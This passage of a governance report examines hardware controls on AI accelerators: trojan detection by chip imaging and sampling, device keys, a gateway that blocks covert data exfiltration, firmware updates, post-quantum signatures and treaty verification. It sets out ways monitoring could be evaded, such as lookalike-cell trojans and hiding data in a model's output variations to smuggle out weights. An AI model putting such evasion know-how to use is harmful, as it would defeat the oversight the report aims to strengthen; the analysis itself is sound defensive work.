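In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of vias, which are tiny vertical connections in each cell. The method averages many copies of a cell to get a clearer picture of what each type should look like. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier method had missed.

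| Chip generation | Changes found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The false-alarm figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 2023 ones include false alarms from the search for added cells. Still, the new method did much better on the 28-nanometre chip and much worse on the 65-nanometre one, where it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, since they fail in different ways.

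The 2023 team chose its 24 replacements at random, so finding all of them is weak evidence that the method would catch a knowledgeable attacker, who could choose cells that look alike. In all four libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found cells that have different functions but look identical or nearly identical in the images. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs that their method couldn't tell apart. They used lookalike cells to design two versions of a small processor that give any program the highest level of access. They didn't manufacture these processors, but they conclude that images like those from 2023 wouldn't reveal the changes.

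Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells are so similar. Designers can avoid using the cells in the problem pairs, though they have to do this before fabrication. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble any cell that was supposed to be there. Leaving out the nine cell types in the 28-nanometre pairs increased the test design's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, so the precaution seems well worth taking for any chip that will carry a usage control.

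Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. They say no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to change the chip. They also expect lookalike cells to become more common in newer processes, but their evidence comes from four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres.

The test chips were tiny compared with an accelerator. The 28-nanometre chip had about 1.5 million cells. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or roughly 8 billion cells if each cell averages ten transistors, which is more than 5,000 times as many. At the pace of the 2023 experiment, one microscope would take over 20 years to image them all. Faster equipment designed for chips exists, and inspectors could use several microscopes, but checking whole accelerators this way would still be a huge job.

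Hallman asks whether inspectors need to analyse the whole chip or only the part where a threat matters. A partial check would be easier with a guarantee processor in its own block on the die than with Petrie's thousands of scattered off-switches. With either design, inspectors who checked only the control could miss a change elsewhere on the chip that lets work bypass it.

Infrared imaging leaves the chip intact. The light passes through silicon and shows roughly where the transistors are, but Flashbots notes that it can't show the wiring or small changes. It also requires a clear view of the back of the chip, which a sensing mesh or protective coating would block. Inspectors would have to examine the chip before it was sealed, and someone would have to guard it between the inspection and the sealing.

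### How many chips should an inspector check?

If imaging destroys the chip, the inspector has to examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose someone has altered a share *p* of a large batch. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is unaltered is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* chips in the sample are unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The inspector therefore finds at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

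If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one altered chip. If only 0.1% are altered, the chance falls to about 26%, and reaching 95% would take a sample of around 3,000. In a batch of 100,000 accelerators, 0.1% is 100 chips, which is too few to train a leading model but could be enough to steal one.

These figures are correct only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If 1% of chips were altered and inspectors recognised only half of those they examined, 300 inspections would find at least one about 78% of the time. If they recognised none, perhaps because the attacker had used lookalike cells, inspecting more chips wouldn't help.

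Sampling matters most when someone has altered or swapped individual chips. A trojan in the foundry's masks affects every chip made from them, so *p* is 100% and an inspector who could recognise the trojan would find it in any one chip. For that kind of attack, one very careful inspection is a better use of effort than 300 quick ones.

The sample also has to be random and outside the manufacturer's control. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to inspectors at random, then assigning the chips that weren't destroyed to buyers at random. The manufacturer then couldn't steer altered chips to a particular customer or a friendly inspector.

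Disputes would be hard to settle because the examination destroys the chip, so a second inspector can't repeat it. The first inspector would have pictures, but Flashbots points out that it's hard to prove which chip they came from. A dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer by presenting pictures of a different chip.

### What a device key can prove

Checking a key is much quicker than imaging a chip. The manufacturer records the public key of each genuine chip in a register, and the chip signs an attestation with the matching private key. If the signature matches an entry in the register, the inspector knows that the signer holds a genuine chip's key.

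A signature check should catch a counterfeit that has no valid key. It won't reveal a trojan, because a genuine chip with altered circuits still has its key and can sign with it. It may also miss a swapped die if someone has copied the key.

Whether someone can copy a chip's key depends on how the chip gets it. Flashbots warns that a factory that generates the key and loads it onto the chip can keep a copy. The chip could instead generate the key itself, using electrical noise or a physically unclonable function, which relies on tiny manufacturing differences. Flashbots favours combining these methods and waiting to generate the key until the chip reaches its inspector or operator, so that fewer people handle the chip while it contains a secret.

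The inspector also has to trust whoever runs the register not to approve fake chips. That could be awkward between rival states if a company in one of them owned the register.

Repeated attestation could help catch swaps that happen after inspection. Flashbots proposes sending random challenges to chips every few minutes or hours, so that a chip taken to a laboratory would miss some. But ordinary network failures would also cause missed challenges.

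Most chips don't yet have such a system. Judging by Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, the problem seems to be lack of adoption more than lack of technology. Several industry groups have defined schemes that use permanent physical identities and independent certificate authorities, but companies have implemented them only patchily.

### Using processors from several suppliers

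The parties could use processors from several suppliers and have them check one another, instead of proving that one chip is trustworthy. *AuthenTree* proposes a version of this approach for packages that contain several chiplets. The method uses multi-party computation, in which several devices jointly compute a result without revealing their secrets to each other, so that trust doesn't depend on a single chiplet.

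Suppose a control follows the majority of three processors, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7%.

The benefit shrinks if the processors share a weakness. Three companies might use the same foundry, license the same block or rely on the same design software. The suppliers could also collude, which is the possibility Rekhi and colleagues examine.

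If the voting rule requires all three processors to approve a job, one honest processor can block a forbidden job, but one faulty or malicious processor can also stop legitimate work. Combining chips from different suppliers doesn't by itself make a system safer. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says that a package of chiplets from several vendors is, to a large degree, only as secure as its least secure chiplet.

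### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem. Their gateway for recording a data centre's traffic contains no processor that both the operator and the inspector have to trust. Each side supplies some of the devices and watches what the other side's devices send.

They watch through passive optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second one. A splitter has no processor that could contain a trojan, and other optical parts stop the watching side from sending anything back.

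The gateway works as follows:

1. A device called a warden removes places to hide messages in the traffic. Network protocols let the sender choose certain numbers freely, so the warden replaces them with random ones. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither controls the result. Both sides can watch the output to confirm that the warden used it.
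2. The warden releases the traffic on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to send a message through timing.
3. A processor that the inspector relies on calculates fingerprints of the contents and sends them to the inspector. The operator gets a copy through a splitter and can check that nothing else is leaving. The operator also controls the timing of this link, and another splitter lets the inspector's side check that the fingerprints haven't changed.
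4. Later, the inspector chooses some fingerprints at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a separate facility, which reruns the work and checks that the results agree.

The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% of the records were false. Unlike imaging, these checks don't destroy anything, so the inspector can keep making them.

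Storage looks affordable. The operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster might need to keep 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data for a year's activity. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Their estimate is deliberately pessimistic and doesn't allow for compression.

Each side still has to trust its own devices, which may be difficult for a country that buys its chips from a rival. FPGAs would help because a foundry can't easily anticipate the circuit that someone will load later.

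The gateway is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It doesn't stop the work itself or determine which work is allowed, and it has no effect on chips outside the monitored site. It also works only if the data has no other way out, so guards and inspections would have to rule out hidden radio links, signals sent over power lines and other routes.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. The model can give slightly different answers to the same request, and an operator could use those differences to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token when the inspector reruns the work. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster runs at full capacity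 and the operator controls every answer. Faking hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day.

The gateway's success may therefore depend on whether inspectors can reproduce a model's answers exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that this is possible if the operator records details such as the software version and which requests the computer processed together. Inspectors could then rerun the computation on identical hardware, while similar splitters control what that hardware can communicate.

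*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes a related proposal to combine narrow-purpose monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. It describes this as possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Verifying the data centre would raise the same questions about its chips, but there would be far fewer chips to check.

The complete gateway still needs a hardware test. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with a single AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and a second server for verification.

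## What happens when a fixed control has a flaw or the rules change?

Even a perfect inspection only shows that a chip matches its design, and the design may be wrong. Engineers can usually fix a mistake in firmware with an update, but a mistake in fixed-function logic or read-only boot code lasts as long as the chip does. The same is true of a built-in rule that no longer makes sense, or a signature check whose algorithm is no longer secure.

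### A flaw that needed a new chip

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer on one chip. According to heise's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller*, the British company Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024, and a hacking challenge exposed some of its weak points. Raspberry Pi's *rp2350 a4 rp2354 and a new hacking challenge* lists three of these as security vulnerabilities in the boot ROM, which holds the chip's read-only startup code.

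Nobody can rewrite read-only code, so Raspberry Pi put corrected code into a new revision of the chip, A4. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025) reported the revision in July, about 11 months after the launch. heise describes it as a "metal spin", which usually means that the manufacturer changes the chip's wiring layers but not the transistors. That is quicker and cheaper than designing a new chip.

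A4 is a drop-in replacement, so a company that builds products around the RP2350 can switch to it without redesigning its circuit boards. But chips already sold in the earlier revision still have the old boot code. An ordinary customer who cares about security can buy the new chip, while the owner of a restricted accelerator might prefer to keep the flawed one.

The new revision also fixed an electrical fault at the chip's pins, which designers had worked around by adding external resistors. Some flaws in a usage control might have similar workarounds, but the owner would have to install them and would have little reason to restore a restriction.

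Raspberry Pi also added new defences to the boot code and offered $20,000 for a practical attack on another of the chip's protections. Developers of usage controls would benefit from offering similar rewards, preferably while the design is still a prototype. The first challenge found real flaws, but the chip was already on sale by then.

### How long would replacement take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that displacing accelerators without a control would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. This includes 1 to 4 years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old chips to fall behind. The estimate also applies to accelerators whose control is broken.

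If someone found a flaw on 1 January 2027 and the designers started work that day, the flawed chips would stop mattering for frontier development sometime between September 2030 and November 2034.

The first part of the estimate is uncertain because NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major architectural change takes three years. Repairing a small flaw might be much quicker, as it was for the RP2350, though an accelerator is a far more complicated chip. But even if the repair took no time, the second part would still mean a wait of 2.7 to 3.9 years.

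Old accelerators stop being useful at the frontier because companies keep installing much larger numbers of better ones. Petrie and Aarne note that old chips would take longer to displace if this growth slowed. They think that could happen after 2030, when AI computing might need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

Chips too old for frontier development can still do other things, such as running a stolen model. Flawed chips might sell at a premium to people who want to avoid the control. The 3.7 to 7.9 years therefore measure how long a flaw could affect the largest training runs, and smaller-scale misuse could continue for longer.

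Expiring licences offer a faster but harsher remedy. If the flaw is in a meter, for example, the authoriser can stop issuing licences to the affected chips, which will stop working when their current licences run out. Honest owners would lose the use of their chips too. The remedy fails if the flaw is in the licence check itself.

### Rules change faster than chips

In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it 15 months later, in January 2025. A chip designer who started building that threshold into hardware on the day Biden signed the order might well not have finished by then. Also in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a new framework for exporting AI chips and models, which the Trump administration said in May it would rescind.

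A threshold can also go out of date while the law stays the same. The number of operations used in training is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, then after 3.7 years a fixed limit would allow a model that would originally have needed 13 times as much computing. After 7.9 years, it would allow one that would originally have needed about 240 times as much.

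Changes in model design can cause harder problems. Petrie and Aarne describe a check in which the developer declares all the steps of a computation in advance and the guarantee processor confirms that the accelerator follows them. This works for a dense neural network, which performs the same steps whatever data it receives. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of data to different parts of the network, so the developer cannot list all its steps in advance. Two of the three models in Ma and Forzani's throttling tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x7B, use this design. A chip hardwired to check declared steps would have to reject such models or let them run unchecked. As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne suggest logging each operation as it happens.

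Even a well-designed rule contains numbers that somebody will want to adjust. In one of Petrie and Aarne's examples, the system stops a workload at 10^26 operations and holds back data from outside for three months. The delay is meant to stop a developer from saving the model and immediately resuming it as a new workload. They calculate that reaching 10^27 operations through successive workloads would take at least 30 months. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the field is moving, and a regulator might reasonably want a different figure two years later.

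Some fixed controls avoid this problem by leaving policy off the chip. Petrie's hard-wired off-switch contains no compute threshold, so the authoriser can change its reasons for signing licences at any time. However, the design relies heavily on the signature algorithm.

### A signature check can't learn a new algorithm

A licence is only useful if nobody can forge the authoriser's signature. That depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve, which is well tested but not certain.

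Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge either kind. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. ML-DSA is the main US standard for post-quantum signatures. A related standard, ML-KEM, lets two devices agree on a secret key, but ML-DSA matters more for usage controls because licences and updates both depend on signatures.

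If someone learned to forge the signatures that a hard-wired check accepts, they could issue licences for every chip containing the same public key. Each additional chip would then take almost no extra effort, less than any physical attack on individual chips would require. Thousands of copies of the check on each chip wouldn't help if they all used the broken algorithm.

A signature algorithm in a usage control has to stay secure only for the working life of the hardware, because a forged licence is useless once the chip is. Encryption may have to last longer, since an adversary can record messages today and decrypt them years later. Going by the replacement estimate, though, the signature algorithm could still have to last most of a decade from the start of a new design.

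NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible" to update after purchase, and that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. Keenan Skelly, founder of Divergent Labs, says in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) that owners can't patch devices with factory-set cryptography and have to replace them.

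### What the late-2026 results broke

The NSA's warning came two days after Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. The two events concern different findings, though many people conflated them.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking lattice-based cryptography means solving hard problems about those points. ML-DSA and ML-KEM use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

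The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break either standard, ML-DSA or ML-KEM. Against both, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions.

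The result is important because the computation the new attack needs grows quasi-polynomially with the size *n*, more like *n*^(log *n*) than 2^*n*. Raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 would increase the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^1024 under exponential growth, but only from 2^64 to 2^100 under quasi-polynomial growth, using logarithms to base 2. These figures show only the pattern of growth and leave out the other factors that make the real attack require so much computation.

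ML-DSA and ML-KEM also don't grow in that way. CIRG explains that their stronger versions use more components, each still of size 256. Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage only at extremely large sizes. Anthropic found no better attack that works on ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra pattern. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

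CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic, quoted in Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, is "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

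The other findings are secret. On 2 December, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these don't pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA didn't specify which systems they affect (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their unpublished research poses no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

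*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues about what the secret findings might be. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more broadly than most people do. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers that there may be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Neither claim has official confirmation.

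An earlier case did involve recovering keys. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked out usable signing keys from two public challenge keys for HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, which is a candidate for a future signature standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), this took a few hours on one server and affected no deployed system.

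| Cryptography | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ML-DSA and ML-KEM | Not broken; the new quantum attack is slower than earlier ones at the sizes in use |
| Unstructured lattices | No better attack found, and some new evidence in their favour |
| HAWK | AI recovered keys for a small challenge version; nobody had deployed it |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Vulnerable to a future large quantum computer; unconfirmed reports of a newer weakness in some curves |

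The uncertainty matters to a chip designer almost as much as the attacks do. A designer who had wired in an elliptic-curve check would worry about the secret findings, and one who had picked HAWK as a promising newcomer would have more reason to regret the choice. ML-DSA still looks reasonable, but its designers' long-term confidence in the mathematics may not be enough for a circuit that nobody can replace.

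### Planning for a change of algorithm

Official timetables are changing too. On 21 October, NIST approved its plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Six weeks later, according to Soghoian, the agency said it would soon release a faster timeline for retiring the older algorithms.

Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. According to Matishak and Martin, a June 2026 executive order also sets a 2031 deadline for moving signatures in the government's most important systems to such algorithms. These rules don't cover private AI data centres in general. But an accelerator that went on sale now with a hard-wired elliptic-curve check might still be useful at the frontier well after 2031, even if designers began replacing it in January 2027.

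The usual answer is cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms, including those in hardware and firmware, without losing security or interrupting operations. Fixed-function logic can't replace its algorithm, because the algorithm is part of the circuit. An FPGA can load a new circuit, but the algorithm that authenticates the bitstream is itself fixed.

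CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms that rely on different kinds of mathematics. A hybrid suits fixed hardware better because it doesn't require changing the chip. If the chip requires a valid signature from each algorithm before it accepts a licence, an attacker has to break both algorithms. A chip that accepted either signature would be only as strong as the weaker algorithm.

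Using two algorithms takes more space and gives designers more chances to make a mistake. Ryan warns that, for systems already using the lattice standards, rushing to change keys or algorithms is riskier than keeping the current ones. Hardware designers have more reason to be careful, since they can't correct a hurried implementation later.

### A small fixed root with changeable rules

The usual compromise is to fix only a small root of trust, which accepts authorised updates to everything else. The fixed part checks signatures and controls which firmware can run. The changeable part contains thresholds, methods of measuring work and other rules likely to go out of date.

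Two open designs show that this arrangement is practical. Both have read-only boot code that checks signed firmware. Caliptra, a CHIPS Alliance design from a group including AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, goes inside larger chips. OpenTitan, a project Google helped start, is a design for a separate security chip, which entered production in 2025. Either design could support a usage control, though neither is one itself.

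Both projects have also prepared for their cryptography to become outdated. Caliptra's newer version checks both a post-quantum and an elliptic-curve signature on its firmware. OpenTitan's boot code supports post-quantum signatures based on hash functions rather than lattices. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to use quantum-resistant signatures too, and point to work on secure boot by zeroRISC, a company that builds on OpenTitan.

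The compromise makes the unrepairable part much smaller, but that part is critical. The three RP2350 vulnerabilities were in the chip's boot ROM, which this approach keeps fixed. If the root accepts firmware it should reject, an attacker can replace all the rules above it.

### Requiring three keys out of five

A changeable rule needs someone to authorise changes. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip should accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* chosen parties sign it. Suppose the five parties are two rival states, two neutral states and an international agency, and any three can approve an update. The chip would process it as follows:

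1. It calculates a hash of the new firmware.
2. It ignores any signature from someone who isn't on its list of five, and any second signature from a party it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted valid signatures from three different parties.

If an update arrives with two signatures from the first rival state, one from a neutral state and one forgery, the chip counts two valid signers and rejects the update. If the agency also signs, the count reaches three and the chip accepts the update.

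A low *k* makes it easier for thieves to gather enough keys, while a high *k* makes it easier for missing or uncooperative parties to block a repair. Suppose each party independently has a 5% chance of losing control of its key to the same attacker and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable when an urgent update is ready.

| Signatures required | Chance the attacker has enough keys | Chance too few parties are available |
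|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five signatures balances the two risks, but only if the parties are independent. If three of them are close allies, they may act together, and the other two would then have no protection. Negotiating who holds the keys could therefore matter more than setting the number of signatures.

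Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures required should depend on the change. Moving a threshold within an agreed range might take three signatures, while replacing the whole system might take four. Updates can also change the approval rules. If three signatures were enough for that, three parties could remove the other two from the list, so such an update should probably need at least as many signatures as any other.

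The part of the chip that counts the signatures also matters. If ordinary firmware counts them, and the manufacturer's key alone can authorise new firmware, then the manufacturer can replace the counting code and bypass all five parties. To prevent this, the fixed root has to enforce the approval rule itself, or at least require the same approvals for any firmware that enforces it, which adds complexity to a root that nobody can repair.

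### From trusting the factory to trusting the key holders

With a completely fixed control, the parties have to trust the designer and the factory, but nobody gains further power over the circuit after the sale. An updatable control still depends on the factory for its root of trust, and also on the key holders for as long as the chips are in use, a period in which governments and alliances change.

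The key holders may also disagree about a repair. In the three-of-five example, any three parties can block an update. They might refuse to sign even if they accept that the flaw is serious, because the update also changes a rule they like or because the flaw benefits them.

Another worry is a secret update. Petrie and Aarne point out that it's easy to prove that a party signed something, since anyone can check the signature, but proving that it did not sign something would probably require trustworthy evidence from every device that holds its private key. Requiring three signatures helps, because three parties would have to keep the secret, but it can't rule out a secret update that applies to only a few chips.

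### Making owners install the update

An approved update has no effect until someone installs it. This is fine if the chip only has to report how it's used, because its attestation can include the version of the rules it's running. For a control that restricts the owner, Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run.

Suppose licences last 90 days and version 13 fixes a flaw in version 12. From 1 March 2027, the authoriser requires version 13 in every new licence. An owner who loaded a licence on 28 February can keep running version 12 until 29 May. After that, the chip stops until the owner installs version 13. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* similarly suggests blocking any chip that hasn't installed a firmware update in, for example, three months.

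Replacement is estimated to take about 15 to 32 times as long as the ninety days for an update. The ninety days don't include the time needed to write the update and collect the signatures, but the difference in speed is still the strongest argument for changeable rules.

Shorter licences would get repairs installed sooner but would be more work for operators, especially in data centres cut off from outside networks. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Operators could then receive licences without risking a leak through the same link.

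If a licence allows a number of clock cycles instead of a number of days, an owner can leave a chip idle and use the saved cycles later under the old rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reduce this risk. Measuring the licence in days would avoid it, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't alter.

Minimum versions also give the authoriser considerable power. A licence that required version 14 before anyone had released it would stop the chip completely. If a single authority issued the licences, it could shut down every chip without consulting the five key holders. The parties would therefore need to share control of licences as well as updates.

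### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A country that buys restricted accelerators may fear that a later update will make them useless. Petrie and Aarne discuss a baseline version of the rules that slows the accelerator but nobody can revoke, so the owner could always return to it, whatever the key holders decided. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists a maximum cluster size as one possible baseline for small-scale uses.

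Setting the baseline is difficult. If it allowed 20% of normal performance, an owner with 100,000 accelerators would always have the equivalent of 20,000, which is still a large cluster. At 1%, the owner would have the equivalent of 1,000, and the guarantee might be worth little to a buyer.

The baseline also brings back the problem that updates were supposed to solve. If its speed limit has a flaw that lets the accelerator run at full performance, the key holders can write a corrected version. But they can't use a minimum version number to force owners to install it, because the chip is designed to always accept the baseline. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could patch such a flaw without the users' cooperation. Users who want to exploit the flaw are the least likely to cooperate, so the only complete remedy would be to replace the chips.

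A baseline should therefore be as simple as possible. Engineers can test a fixed cap on speed or on the number of connected chips fairly thoroughly. A permanent list of allowed workloads, another option in the flexHEG proposal, would be much harder to test because people will keep inventing new workloads for as long as the chips last.

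## How much protection do export controls and international agreements need?

The protection a chip needs depends on who wants to defeat its usage controls and what they would gain, so a control with a known weakness may still be good enough. A location check that a specialised laboratory could fool might still catch most smugglers, who have no such laboratory. But an off-switch that the same laboratory could defeat would be a poor safeguard against a government.

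### Smugglers, companies and states

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers: commercial companies, well-resourced groups that aren't states, and states. Money is only one of the differences between them.

A company that trains large models has staff, offices and customers in places where a regulator can search and fine it. It might understate a figure in a report, but secretly modifying thousands of chips would involve many employees, any of whom could reveal it. Ansari suggests adapting accelerators' existing performance counters for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers. These counters are the cheapest option and the weakest against an adversary, but auditors could compare their readings with the provider's billing records.

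A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opening, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) lists university purchases as another likely route into China. Customs records give some idea of the scale of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

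Someone who smuggles chips for a living has little reason to open one, but the buyer may. A control that only reports a chip's location mainly has to withstand tampering by the smuggler. One that stops the chip from working has to withstand tampering by whoever ends up with it, possibly an organisation with access to a state's laboratories.

States have the most expertise in tampering, but an agreement can still constrain how they use it. A government that cheats secretly has to keep its engineers quiet and leave every seal looking intact, so tamper evidence is useful against it. Petrie and Aarne consider a harder case for flexHEG, in which a state openly breaks the agreement. Tamper evidence helps very little there because the state no longer has to hide what it is doing.

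The table matches these adversaries to some of the proposed purposes of usage controls. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has tested most of these controls against a serious attacker.

| Purpose | Main adversary | What defeat would mean | Protection that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diverted chips | Smuggler | Investigators miss a lead | Signed location checks in software or firmware, plus inspections |
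| Checking a company's reports | Company under domestic law | A false figure goes unnoticed | A signed meter, tamper evidence and audits |
| Verifying a treaty | State cheating in secret | A large violation goes unnoticed | Tamper evidence, inspections and other independent checks |
| Stopping a chip that nobody can inspect | Smuggler's customer, possibly with state help | The owner gets full use of the chip | Strong tamper resistance or a tamper response, on every chip |
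| Keeping a model's weights secret | State or criminal group | One compromised device may be enough | The strongest available, on every device that holds the weights |

### Checking past use and limiting future use

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and each accelerator keeps a signed log of its work inside a sealed casing. An intact seal and a complete log give inspectors good evidence of what the chip did. If somebody has broken the seal, the inspectors may never find out, but they may not need to.

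*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a government won't cooperate. Other governments can presume that it has something to hide, or the treaty can make refusal itself a violation. A treaty on AI could treat broken seals the same way. The accelerator can keep working after someone tampers with it, because the evidence only has to last until the next inspection. A false alarm therefore leads to a dispute but doesn't ruin the chip.

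Periodic inspections could come too late to stop a large training run, though. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. Inspectors who came every three months would interrupt the slower run, but the faster one could finish between visits. They would still discover the violation, but by then the developer could have copied the model and moved it elsewhere.

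Tamper evidence therefore suits rules where a few weeks' delay is acceptable, or where the threat of later punishment is enough to deter cheating. It also requires someone to inspect the hardware and someone to act on the findings.

A limit on future use may have to work without any of these people. Nobody will check the seal on an accelerator that a smuggler has delivered to an unknown data centre. To keep that accelerator from working, the chip has to enforce the limit itself, either by surviving an attack with its control intact or by shutting down when it detects one. The difficulties with secure enclosures, such as false alarms and sensors that lose power, then become serious.

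Governments can enforce an agreement without an off-switch in the chips. They could refuse to sell more accelerators to a state that broke its seals, or impose sanctions on it. These responses are slower than an off-switch and leave the existing chips running, but they don't require a chip that can resist tampering by its owner.

### A standard borrowed from nuclear inspection

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim for tamper-evident assurance, like that of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, rather than for being absolutely tamper-proof. IAEA inspectors measure stored plutonium, seal the containers and watch them with cameras, so that if a government diverts any, other governments hear about it in time to respond. The inspectors cannot stop the government from taking it.

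The agency defines "in time" fairly precisely. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, and sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice that much missing. An equivalent standard for AI would need to specify a number of accelerators and a detection time. For the 10^26 cap, inspectors might aim to notice 10,000 diverted H100s within six months, well before those chips could finish a training run of that size.

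This is a more achievable target than making every chip unbreakable, because it allows for seals that an expert can occasionally defeat.

The comparison with plutonium has limits. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same, but officials would have to keep revising the threshold number of accelerators as training methods improved. Inspectors can also check stored plutonium by weighing it, whereas the log may be the only direct record of a finished computation unless the operator has kept the model and its data. The device that writes the log therefore has to be more trustworthy than a seal on a container, even if it doesn't have to block any computation.

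### The mechanisms that treaties need are the least mature

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are the least mature. These are on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training (evidence that a developer trained a model in the way it claims) and enforcement built into hardware.

The mechanisms that already work depend heavily on cooperation. Cloud companies record which chips a customer used and for how long for billing purposes, but each company's records cover only its own business. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one test, it was 95% accurate across ten types of model. Ansari notes that researchers haven't systematically tested how well this works when somebody disguises the training as other work.

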